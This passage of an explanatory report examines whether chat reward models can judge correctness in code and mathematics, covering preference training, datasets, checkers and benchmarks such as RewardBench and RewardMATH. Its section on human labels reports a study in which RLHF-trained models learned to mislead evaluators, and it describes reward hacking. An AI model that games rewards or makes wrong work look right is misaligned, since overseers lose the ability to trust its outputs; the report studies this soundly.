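# Whether general chat reward models can judge correctness in code and mathematics

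## What a chat reward model is and how its judgement of correctness is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score that should be higher for better responses. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to train them and to pick the best of several draft replies. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person or another model read two replies to the same prompt and marked the better one. A general chat reward model is one whose comparisons come mainly from everyday chatbot use. Its builders did not design it for mathematics or programming, but chatbot users ask for both, so its score is also used to judge whether a program works or a solution is right. Experiments can determine how well it does this, but researchers must take care over what the score means and what they compare it with.

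### From preferences to a score

The best-known use of these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT made famous. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. In the last step, the language model (now called the policy) writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also penalises the policy more heavily the further its output drifts from that of a frozen copy of the starting model.

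The raw material for the reward model is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label that says which one the judge preferred. To build the network, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that reads its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) and turns it into a single number. They train the result with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that infers the strength of competitors from who beat whom. If r(chosen) and r(rejected) are the two scores, the model puts the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response at

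P = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a labeller preferred response A to response B, and the partly trained network scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the network's predicted probability that A is preferred is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is about four and a half times as large for the swapped scores as for the original ones.

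*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the training procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The formula has no term for correctness, so the calculation is the same even if the labeller chose a program because it looked tidy, or misread a proof. Any sensitivity to correctness in the reward model must come from the labels or from what the underlying language model learned before preference training.

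### What the comparisons are about

So the content of the comparisons matters. More than four fifths of the comparisons in Meta's private preference data for Llama 3 are general English conversation, according to the company's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Public datasets vary more. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took over 95% of their prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, then removed prompts containing code because their annotators had no expertise in it.

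A year later, by contrast, the successor dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used annotators with software engineering experience for its code portion. In addition to applying the standard guidelines, they had to assess whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. A preference label on a program in this dataset therefore reflects several qualities, including whether the program works.

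Chat data usually contain little mathematics. The clearest exception is the collection in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which was assembled from public sources and deliberately favours mathematics and code. Nearly three quarters of its pairs are synthetic and were labelled using another reward model, ArmoRM. Of five generated responses, the one ArmoRM scored highest became "chosen" and the one it scored lowest became "rejected". Nobody checked the answers against a key at that stage. *RM-R1* (2025), which later trained on part of this collection, describes about 30% of it, mainly mathematics and code, as a problematic subset.

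| Preference data | Size | Code | Mathematics | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (private, 2024) | not given | 6.9% | part of the 5.9% for "reasoning and tools" | human annotators |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,681 pairs | filtered out | no separate figure | human annotators |
| Skywork-Reward 80K (2024) | 81,973 pairs | at least 10% | at least 36% | mostly another reward model |
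| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | 21.9% | part of the 12.2% for science, technology, engineering and mathematics | human specialists |

Newer collections are larger and more mixed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) draws on 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated. *RightDiff* (2026) trains on conversation, mathematics and code, including programs with planted bugs, each paired with its repaired version. Giveaways such as comments that mention the error were removed from these code pairs so that a model cannot identify the better program by its style. The training data of "general" reward models therefore varies widely, and a result for a model trained only on chat may not hold for one trained on thousands of planted bugs.

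### Why the score has no pass mark

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the probability, the loss and the training signal unchanged. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt to the scores also leaves the loss unchanged, as Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

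This makes the scores hard to use for judging correctness in code and mathematics. A wrong proof of a hard theorem may score 3.1 and a correct sum −0.4, and the training objective penalises neither score. A high rank doesn't show that an answer is correct either, because one candidate ranks first even when all of them are wrong. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call this choosing the least bad of many unacceptable options.

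Preference labels could record whether any of the responses is acceptable, but common practice discards this information. HelpSteer3-Preference let annotators mark a pair "Neither response is valid", but excluded any sample that received even one such mark. Rho and Lee propose keeping these judgements by letting the labeller reject all the responses. The model then learns each score as the logarithm of the odds that a labeller would choose the response over rejecting everything, so a score above zero means the labeller would more likely accept the response than reject it. Another way to get a fixed scale is to train on ratings instead of comparisons. The HelpSteer2 team's own reward models do this, predicting annotators' marks from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness and three other attributes. Both scales measure what a labeller would accept or award, so a wrong proof that persuades labellers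 would still score well.

Anyone can run a trained reward model on problems with known answers and look for a score cut-off that separates right from wrong. But that cut-off comes from the known answers, and the training loss does not guarantee that it will hold for other prompts.

### Three kinds of checker

Known answers come from a checker, a procedure that tests correctness directly. Each kind certifies something narrower than "this is right".

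Answer comparison extracts the final answer from a solution and matches it against a reference. It does not check the method, so a pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes gets full marks even though the method is invalid. It can also mark a correct answer wrong if the matching rule does not treat 0.25 and 1/4 as equal.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so they check its behaviour only on those inputs. A leap-year function that only checks whether the year divides by four passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 but fails for 1900, so the tests catch the error only if they include a year like 1900. When Meta's team generated code to train Llama 3, it had the model write its own unit tests, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes this check as an approximation to correctness that catches run-time errors and "some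 semantic errors".

A formal proof checker, such as the one in the proof assistant Lean, takes a theorem and its proof in a formal language and mechanically verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This is by far the strongest certificate of the three, and it would reject a proof that crosses out the sixes. The checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem in English.

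All of these checkers need a reference answer, a set of tests or a formal statement, which an ordinary chat prompt lacks. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason for wanting learned scores, along with the fact that many checkers give a verdict only at the end, with no credit for good steps along the way. A false positive is a wrong response that a checker, a person or a model accepts.

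### Other graders with similar names

Research on grading code and mathematics uses several other models that people also call reward models, and they learn from different material.

A mathematics-specific reward model learns from solutions to mathematical problems, usually ones that a checker has already marked. In the common design, the outcome reward model, each solution has a label y, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and the network outputs a probability p. The loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. Solutions don't need to be paired, and p = 0.5 is a natural cut-off because p estimates the chance that the solution is correct. However, a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, like that of the pupil who crossed out the sixes, still counts as a positive example. Lambert also discusses a hybrid, in which developers pair a correct solution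 with an incorrect one and train with the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting scores still only rank solutions, even though the training labels are based on correctness.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. The labels are typically 1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one, and they take a lot of work to produce because a person or a machine has to check every step. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that some of these models instead estimate how much a step contributes to reaching the right answer. A correct step in an approach that can't reach the answer would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

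An LLM judge is a language model that gives its verdict in words. In the simplest case, a developer gives an ordinary chatbot a question and two responses, and asks it to explain its view and then name a winner or a tie. Developers also train models specifically for judging. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), another survey, classes these as generative reward models. *RM-R1* and *RightDiff* are both examples. An LLM judge can work through the problem before giving a verdict, whereas a scalar reward model reads the response once and outputs a number.

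Researchers define "outcome reward model" differently. Liu and colleagues use the term for any model that scores a whole response, including ordinary chat reward models, while Lambert reserves it for models trained on correctness labels. A result about "outcome reward models" can therefore concern either, and the only way to tell which is to check the training data.

### Three ways to test the score

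Researchers test how well a reward model judges correctness in three main ways. The simplest is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores a correct response above an incorrect one to the same problem. Guessing gives 50%. The source of the pairs matters a good deal. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) drew 32 responses to each problem from the same language model. The problems came from established test sets that include competition mathematics and short Python exercises, and each test set's own checker labelled the responses. They then sampled five correct-incorrect pairs per problem. The mistakes in these pairs are ones a model really made, and because both responses come from the same model, differences in style are less likely to reveal which is correct. They also used the scores to classify individual responses as right or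 wrong, but first had to rescale them within each problem because no fixed score separates correct responses from incorrect ones.

In best-of-N selection, the reward model scores N responses to each problem, and the experimenter runs the checker on the highest-scoring one. The result is the share of problems for which that response is correct. Experimenters compare it with the accuracy of a single random response and with coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the N responses is correct, which a perfect selector would match. If each response has an independent 20% chance of being right, four of them have 59% coverage, and a selector can score anywhere from below 20% up to 59%. A third comparison is majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer and needs no reward model. Developers also use best-of-N selection when building models. Meta's team had its reward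 model pick the best of 10 to 30 responses and trained Llama 3 on the selected responses.

High pairwise accuracy does not guarantee good selection. Suppose a reward model scores 32 responses, half of them correct, and ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, except for one incorrect response that it ranks first. It orders 240 of the 256 correct-incorrect pairs correctly, an accuracy of 94%, but best-of-32 selection returns the incorrect response. Such a response is more likely to appear as the number of sampled responses grows.

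The most demanding test is to train a policy against the reward model and then measure, with a checker, how many new problems the policy solves. It also takes the most compute, since each reward model needs its own training run. Frick and colleagues carried out such runs, but they judged the resulting chatbots by people's votes, which don't directly measure correctness. Unlike selection from a fixed model, training changes the policy in response to the score, so the policy can move towards whatever the reward model overrates. Its reward then rises while its work gets no better, a problem known as reward hacking.

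*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-N selection, but can do worse than a less accurate one when used as the reward in training. Selection uses only the order of the scores, while the training update also depends on their size. If right answers score only slightly above wrong ones, the policy gets very little push towards them, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only preserve the correct ranking, which is true for selecting the best response but too optimistic for training.

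In these tests, a general chat reward model scores a language model's responses to problems that a checker can grade, without access to the checker's verdicts. Pairwise comparisons measure how much more often than half the time it scores a correct response above an incorrect one, and whether that advantage remains when the incorrect one is better written. Selection tests measure whether its highest-scored response among N is correct more often than a random pick or a majority vote, and how often it chooses an incorrect response when a correct one is available. Training tests measure whether a policy solves more problems after being trained on its scores.

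## How much correctness human preference labels carry

A reward model can learn about correctness from human labels only to the extent that the labellers could recognise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They paid people to judge a language model's programs and answers, compared the judgments with known results, and repeated the process after training the model to win approval.

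### Ten minutes per program

The programs were solutions to problems from APPS, a set of algorithmic coding exercises that average 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and could write their own test cases and run the code. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. The researchers had hired 20 students and dropped those who cheated or tested carelessly in a practice round.

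In the other half of the study, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged answers to questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Evaluators in neither half knew whether they were judging work from before or after training.

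The researchers trained models with about seven billion parameters in three runs, each with a different reward. One reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better reply.

| Task and reward | Approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
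| Questions: reward model trained on people's verdicts on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: reward model trained on 38,716 Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the runs, so the models gained approval without getting better at the task. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, although they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less. This suggests that the reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

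The error rates from before training also matter, because they show how accurate people's labels are before any policy has been trained to win their approval. Students who had ten minutes, a code runner and a cash bonus still got 31.3% of their verdicts wrong. The question evaluators got more than 40% wrong, where random guessing would get 50% wrong. Wen and colleagues point out that Arena voters are anonymous and untrained, and may spend only about a minute.

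Students also tended to make the same mistakes. Different students' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated only through the truth, at about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). A pilot study suggests that they shared mistakes because their tests were too simple. Students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, so most of them could mistake a program that handled the easy cases for a correct one.

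An important limit of the programming run is that it used no learned reward model. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train one, so they imitated the students' judgments by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in APPS. This reward correlated well with the students' verdicts (0.59), but a policy trained on it is bound to learn to pass simple tests. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. A chat reward model, which scores code without running it, might have encouraged different behavior, perhaps writing tidy programs with plenty of comments.

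Only the run on Arena votes used a chat reward model, and its task was reading comprehension, so the study never used one to train a policy on code or mathematics. It is still good evidence that people miss many errors in code, and that training on a chat reward model can make wrong arguments more convincing.

### How missed errors teach style

A small calculation shows what a reward model learns from labellers who miss errors. Suppose a labeller compares a correct response with an incorrect one and spots the error 30% of the time. Otherwise, the labeller picks the response with the better style (visible features such as length, formatting or a confident tone) 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, though 30% is close to the 29.8% of wrong answers that the question evaluators rejected after training on Arena votes.

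If the correct response is also the better-styled one, the labeller prefers it with probability

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86.

If it is the plainer one, the probability is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44.

Now fit a Bradley-Terry model that sees only two features of each pair. Let c be +1 if the first response is the correct one and −1 if the second is, and let s be +1 or −1 in the same way for the better-styled response. The difference between the two scores is then

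r(first) − r(second) = w_c · c + w_s · s,

where w_c and w_s are the weights on correctness and style. With the correct response listed first, the two kinds of pair require

σ(w_c + w_s) = 0.86 and σ(w_c − w_s) = 0.44.

The inverse of σ is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so

w_c + w_s = ln(0.86 / 0.14) ≈ 1.815,

w_c − w_s = ln(0.44 / 0.56) ≈ −0.241.

Half their sum gives w_c ≈ 0.79, and half their difference gives w_s ≈ 1.03. These weights reproduce both label rates exactly, so more labels of the same kind would not change them.

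The reward model gives each response a fixed score, so it always ranks a polished wrong response above a plain correct one, by 0.24, even though labellers preferred the wrong response in only 56% of such pairs. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, labellers prefer the correct response 65% of the time, but the reward model ranks it first only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

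| Errors spotted | Correct response preferred when better styled | Correct response preferred when plainer | Weight on correctness | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 44% | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| 40% | 88% | 52% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 96% | 84% | 2.42 | 0.76 |

By the same arithmetic, a reward model can also be more accurate than its labels. At a spotting rate of 40%, the labels are wrong in 30% of pairs (again assuming an even mix), but the fitted model ranks every pair correctly. The threshold is 37.5%, where plain correct responses win half the time. Noisy labels therefore don't in themselves prevent a reward model from judging correctness, because it averages out mistakes that fall evenly on both sides. It does learn mistakes that consistently favour one kind of response.

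When annotators spot 80% of errors, the reward model's weight on correctness triples, but its weight on style falls by only about a quarter. A policy trained against it can still gain 0.76 in reward by improving a response's style without fixing its error. As labels improve, the reward model ranks these pairs correctly well before the incentive to improve style instead of correctness disappears.

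Adding labellers does not necessarily help either. If three people with the same habits vote independently, the majority picks the plain correct response 41% of the time, down from 44% for one person, because a majority vote makes the more likely choice even more likely. They do much better if anyone who spots the error tells the other two. The group then catches it 66% of the time, well past the tipping point.

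The calculation favours the reward model in some ways. It assumes the network can observe correctness directly, when a real network has to work it out from the text. It also leaves out pairs where both responses are right or both are wrong. Labellers in this example would decide those pairs on style alone, so including them would push the style weight above 1.03. People also don't miss errors at random. If 30% of errors are obvious and the rest are invisible to labellers, the label rates stay the same, but a capable network could learn to penalise the obvious errors and rank everything else by style.

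Arena's own analysis, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), comes closest to this fit on real votes. It added terms for response length and markdown formatting to the statistical model behind the chatbot rankings, and the rankings changed. Arena reports that length was the dominant style factor and that markdown effects were secondary. The analysis could estimate a weight for style but not for correctness, because the vote data doesn't include which reply was correct.

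*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive a model's outputs were and found that assertiveness distorted both annotators' marking of errors and their overall preferences. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Asking for separate ratings on several qualities, including accuracy, made language-model judges more accurate but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, biased examples amounting to less than 1% of the data are enough to give a reward model a significant preference for a format.

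### Giving people more time

How often labellers spot errors in code depends heavily on who they are and what they are judging. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Participants in their user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time, and still preferred ChatGPT's answers in 35% of cases because they were comprehensive and articulate. If voters on a chat site were as careful as the study's participants, they would catch 61% of errors, which is comfortably above the tipping point in the calculation.

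*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable result for human labels. Eighteen software developers compared pairs of short Python programs, in which one program was a human-written solution and the other was a model's attempt that had failed a test. The majority vote of three developers was 84.9% accurate, counting a tie as half right. The reported share of ties implies that the developers chose the correct program in about 75% of pairs, called about 19% a tie, and chose wrongly in about 6%. The best language model in the comparison scored 68.9%.

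Those developers knew they were judging correctness, and the programs were short exercises. They did worse on security, where they called 73.9% of pairs equally secure although one program in each had a known vulnerability. None of them reported low confidence on that task. The researchers also asked a looser question, which of two programs the developers would rather use, and this is much closer to what an ordinary preference label records. They started from 309 tasks and ended up with 145 pairs on which three annotators had no conflicting preferences.

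This care is expensive. Each developer took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, so paying three developers California's minimum wage would cost about $6.10 per pair. At that rate, the 8,857 code samples in HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $54,000, which a large company can easily afford, but the 26 million curated pairs in Skywork-Reward-V2 would cost nearly $160 million. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references in model answers, describes checking as the expensive step that preference pipelines leave out.

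People can also miss errors when they have time to look for them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had code reviewed by contractors who produced OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per review. Language models prompted or trained to criticise code still caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The planted bugs were unusually hard because the contractors who wrote them had to check that a critic model sometimes missed them.

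The same team also went back to ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of it not code. Where a critic model claimed to find a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second annotators rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had objected to, and critics sometimes report bugs that don't exist. Still, the gap suggests that a second annotator working without critiques would leave many of these errors uncorrected, much as majority voting does in the calculation above. Critiques made no significant difference to accuracy when contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution to a hard competition problem without running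 any code, and accuracy fell as the problems got harder.

More recently, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a version of Chatbot Arena that runs both programs and lets voters click through the results or edit the code. They argue that two web pages can look equally plausible as source code while only one of them works in a browser. Even so, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculates that voters split 60 to 40 or closer on 41% of BigCodeArena's model pairs, compared with 17.6% on the original Arena. The paper takes this as a sign that code is hard to evaluate even when voters can run it. But the ten models may also have been close in quality, and many of the tasks were websites and games, where votes reflect much besides correctness.

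### What expert annotation repairs

One could reply that these are problems with cheap labels, and that developers of reward models should hire specialists. Even ordinary chat offers some support for this. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), experts who re-judged a sample of the votes agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90%. The paper attributes the gap mostly to crowd users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

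HelpSteer3-Preference is the largest public attempt to use expert annotators for code and technical subjects. Wang and colleagues had software engineers label the code samples and people with a relevant degree label the 4,918 samples in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Three to five people judged each pair independently and wrote a short justification. They could search the internet but not consult a language model. Agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.894 for STEM and 0.897 for code.

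That figure describes the data after cleaning. The team kept the three annotations that agreed best for each pair and discarded pairs where even those differed widely. In the raw labels of MultiPref, another preference dataset, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found real disagreement about the better response in 39% of pairs and a kappa of only 0.268. Each MultiPref pair has four annotations, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Cleaning removes careless work, but it also removes pairs where one expert saw an error that the others missed. The APPS students also showed that people can agree with each other much more than they agree with the correct answer.

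A better test is whether reward models trained on expert labels score correct answers above incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on JudgeBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which only one response is correct.

| Labels used in training | Coding (42 pairs) | Mathematics (56 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, the predecessor | 54.8% | 82.1% |
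| HelpSteer3, general part only | 59.5% | 82.1% |
| HelpSteer3, code part only | 54.8% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer3, STEM part only | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| HelpSteer3, general, STEM and code | 66.7% | 82.1% |

Across all subjects, the model trained on the last combination scored 73.7%, against 64.3% for the best reward model in the original JudgeBench paper, so this generation of chat reward models is clearly better. The table gives little reason to credit the experts' knowledge of mathematics for the improvement, since general labels did just as well in that subject. This suggests that most of the ability came from the underlying language model. On coding, the model trained on the combined data judged only five more pairs correctly than the predecessor (28 against 23), and labels from software engineers alone brought no gain.

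The instruction to weigh comments and coding style probably explains part of that last result, since JudgeBench counts only correctness. The model trained on their labels alone behaves much like the one in the calculation. On RM-Bench, which sets writing style against correctness, it is right 94.0% of the time when the correct response has the stylistic advantage and 52.2% when the wrong one does. Comments can also make correctness harder to judge. In the code-preference study by Liu and colleagues, leaving comments in lowered the accuracy of purpose-built graders trained on code without them, from 63.0% to 59.1% in one case and from 59.5% to 53.3% in another.

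*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that developers choosing between code completions give more weight to clarity, and less to functional correctness, than language-model judges do. People who have to maintain a program have good reason to care whether they can read it, so the engineers did not necessarily label badly. But hiring more qualified people does not separate their judgement of readability from their judgement of correctness. Wang and colleagues suggest using their code labels alongside datasets that focus on correctness.

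## Why high scores on RewardBench did not carry over to RewardMATH

A benchmark can avoid the faults of preference labels by using pairs of responses in which one is known to be correct. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, did this in 2024, and its best scores suggested that chat reward models could judge code and mathematics almost perfectly. Later that year, some of the same models scored between 7% and 37% on RewardMATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, but most of it comes from differences in who wrote the solutions.

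### How RewardBench built its reasoning pairs

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, assembled 1,431 pairs of responses for the reasoning part of RewardBench. In the 447 mathematics pairs, the correct response is a reference solution written by a person, and the incorrect one comes from a version of GPT-4 that had not been through RLHF. The other 984 pairs cover 164 programming tasks in each of six languages, and each contains a working program and a version with a bug. Mathematics and code count equally towards the reasoning score.

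ArmoRM, a chat reward model with eight billion parameters, led RewardBench's original ranking of open models and scored 97.3% on reasoning. It got 98.7% of the mathematics pairs right, and the two scores together imply about 96% on code. Other models scored as low as 35%, well below chance.

Lambert and colleagues knew that reward models tend to favour long responses, so they kept the correct responses about as long as the incorrect ones, or shorter. They also warned that the format of the reasoning pairs might contain spurious correlations. The Allen Institute for AI has since released a harder successor, RewardBench 2.

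### Telling the authors apart

One of the mathematics problems asks for the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution factorises 240 and gives the answer, 900, in two lines. GPT-4's solution takes eight numbered steps, opens with "To start, I want to find the prime factorization", loses a factor of two and arrives at 225. A reward model could score the human solution higher because it checked the factorisation, or because it favours solutions that are shorter or less chatty.

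In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the correct, human-written solutions average 219 tokens, while the incorrect, machine-written ones average 407. The precaution against rewarding length had therefore made shortness a clue that a solution was correct. To see how much such clues matter, they had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions in a step-by-step format, and separately replaced the incorrect solutions with ones from a mix of language models. The table shows pairwise accuracy before and after each change.

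| Reward model | Original RewardBench pairs | Correct solution rewritten | Wrong solution replaced | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.7% | 87.8% | 73.4% | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 75.1% |
| Oasst-RM (1.4B) | 95.1% | 20.2% | 79.5% | 50.6% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9% | 98.4% | 27.3% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

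Oasst-RM falls from 95.1% to 20.2% when the correct solutions are rewritten to be longer, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of length bias. GRM-Gemma-2B seems to use a different shortcut. It nearly always scores GPT-4o's writing above that of the GPT-4 version without RLHF, but it usually scores a chatbot's wrong solution above a person's correct one. When length and authorship are weaker clues to which solution is correct, these two models do no better than guessing.

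ArmoRM's score falls more when the wrong solutions are replaced than when the correct ones are, so brevity can't explain most of its original score. ArmoRM is more likely to have been penalising the style of the original GPT-4 solutions than to be missing subtler errors in the replacements, because the process reward model rejects the replacements much more reliably than the originals. RewardBench therefore overrated some chat reward models and underrated the process reward model, which ranks last of the five on the original pairs and first once both solutions are replaced.

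*reWordBench* (2025) points to a similar weakness in newer reward models. State-of-the-art models score substantially worse when it transforms their inputs in ways that should leave the meaning or the ranking unchanged. The paper suggests that overfitting may account for part of the progress on standard benchmarks.

The code pairs do not have this fault. Correct and incorrect programs often differ by just one or two tokens, so neither length nor the author's style can show which is correct. ArmoRM's roughly 96% on code is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to correctness than its 98.7% on mathematics. But the task is unusual because a planted bug is the only difference between the two programs, and a language model may detect it simply as an unexpected token. When a reward model chooses among separate attempts at a task, the programs also differ in structure, naming and comments.

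To test whether this matters, Kim and colleagues built an alternative set from independent attempts at the same programming tasks, with three passing and three failing programs per task from five language models. Although RewardBench's code pairs avoid the confound, nine reward models' scores on them predicted how well the models picked one of 16 programs for a different set of tasks less accurately than scores on the alternative set did.

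### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

The same group had introduced RewardMATH the year before. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) argued that RewardBench's mathematics part was unreliable because its correct and incorrect solutions looked different and because it made only one comparison per problem. In RewardMATH, a GPT-4 model rewrites the correct solution, which is then compared with nine wrong ones from several language models. The reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, which random guessing would achieve 10% of the time.

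Most reward models scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH. ArmoRM scored 20.5% and the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward 22.2%. InternLM2-7B did best of the chat reward models tested, with 37.3%. LLM judges also did poorly. GPT-4o scored 26.0%, and most judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero, according to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. The near-zero scores are partly an effect of the scoring rule, since those judges tended to give every solution the same mark and a tie for first place counts as a failure.

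ArmoRM's 98.7% and 20.5% are not on the same scale, because beating nine opponents is harder than beating one. If the nine comparisons were independent, a reward model with pairwise accuracy p would win them all with probability

P = p^9.

At p = 0.987 this gives 0.89, so the change of format alone would have lowered ArmoRM's score by about ten points. A score of 20.5% would correspond to a pairwise accuracy of 0.205^(1/9), or about 84%.

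But the comparisons are not independent, because the correct solution has the same score in all nine. If that score happens to be high, it tends to win every comparison. The formula gives a guessing model 0.5^9, or 0.2%, when its true chance is 10%. A better approximation treats the scores of wrong solutions as draws from a bell curve, and the score of the correct solution as a draw from the same curve moved up by d standard deviations. Then

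p = Φ(d/√2) and P = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^9 dx,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. The next table applies both formulas to the pairwise accuracies from the pairs with both solutions changed.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Predicted if independent | Predicted with a shared score | Measured, one against nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 67.5% | 3% | 24% | 20.5% |
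| InternLM2-7B | 75.1% | 8% | 33% | 37.3% |
| Oasst-RM | 50.6% | 0.2% | 10% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 88.9% | 35% | 59% | 59.4% |

The second prediction is within about five points of every measured score, so the RewardMATH results are roughly what these pairwise accuracies should produce. ArmoRM's pairwise accuracy fell from 98.7% on RewardBench to 67.5% on RewardMATH. This is a smaller drop than the one to 20.5%, but the model still got almost a third of the RewardMATH pairs wrong.

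Chat reward models have improved since. The model trained on all of HelpSteer3's preference data scored 82.1% on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs. By the shared-score formula, that would fall to about 44% if each correct solution had to outscore nine incorrect ones, though the comparison with RewardMATH is rough because JudgeBench uses different problems.

### Which benchmark predicts selection and training

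Kim and colleagues also reported in 2024 that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of policies optimised against the reward models, while RewardBench scores showed almost no correlation. Their 2025 study gives the details for 14 reward models, including nine that score whole responses and five process reward models.

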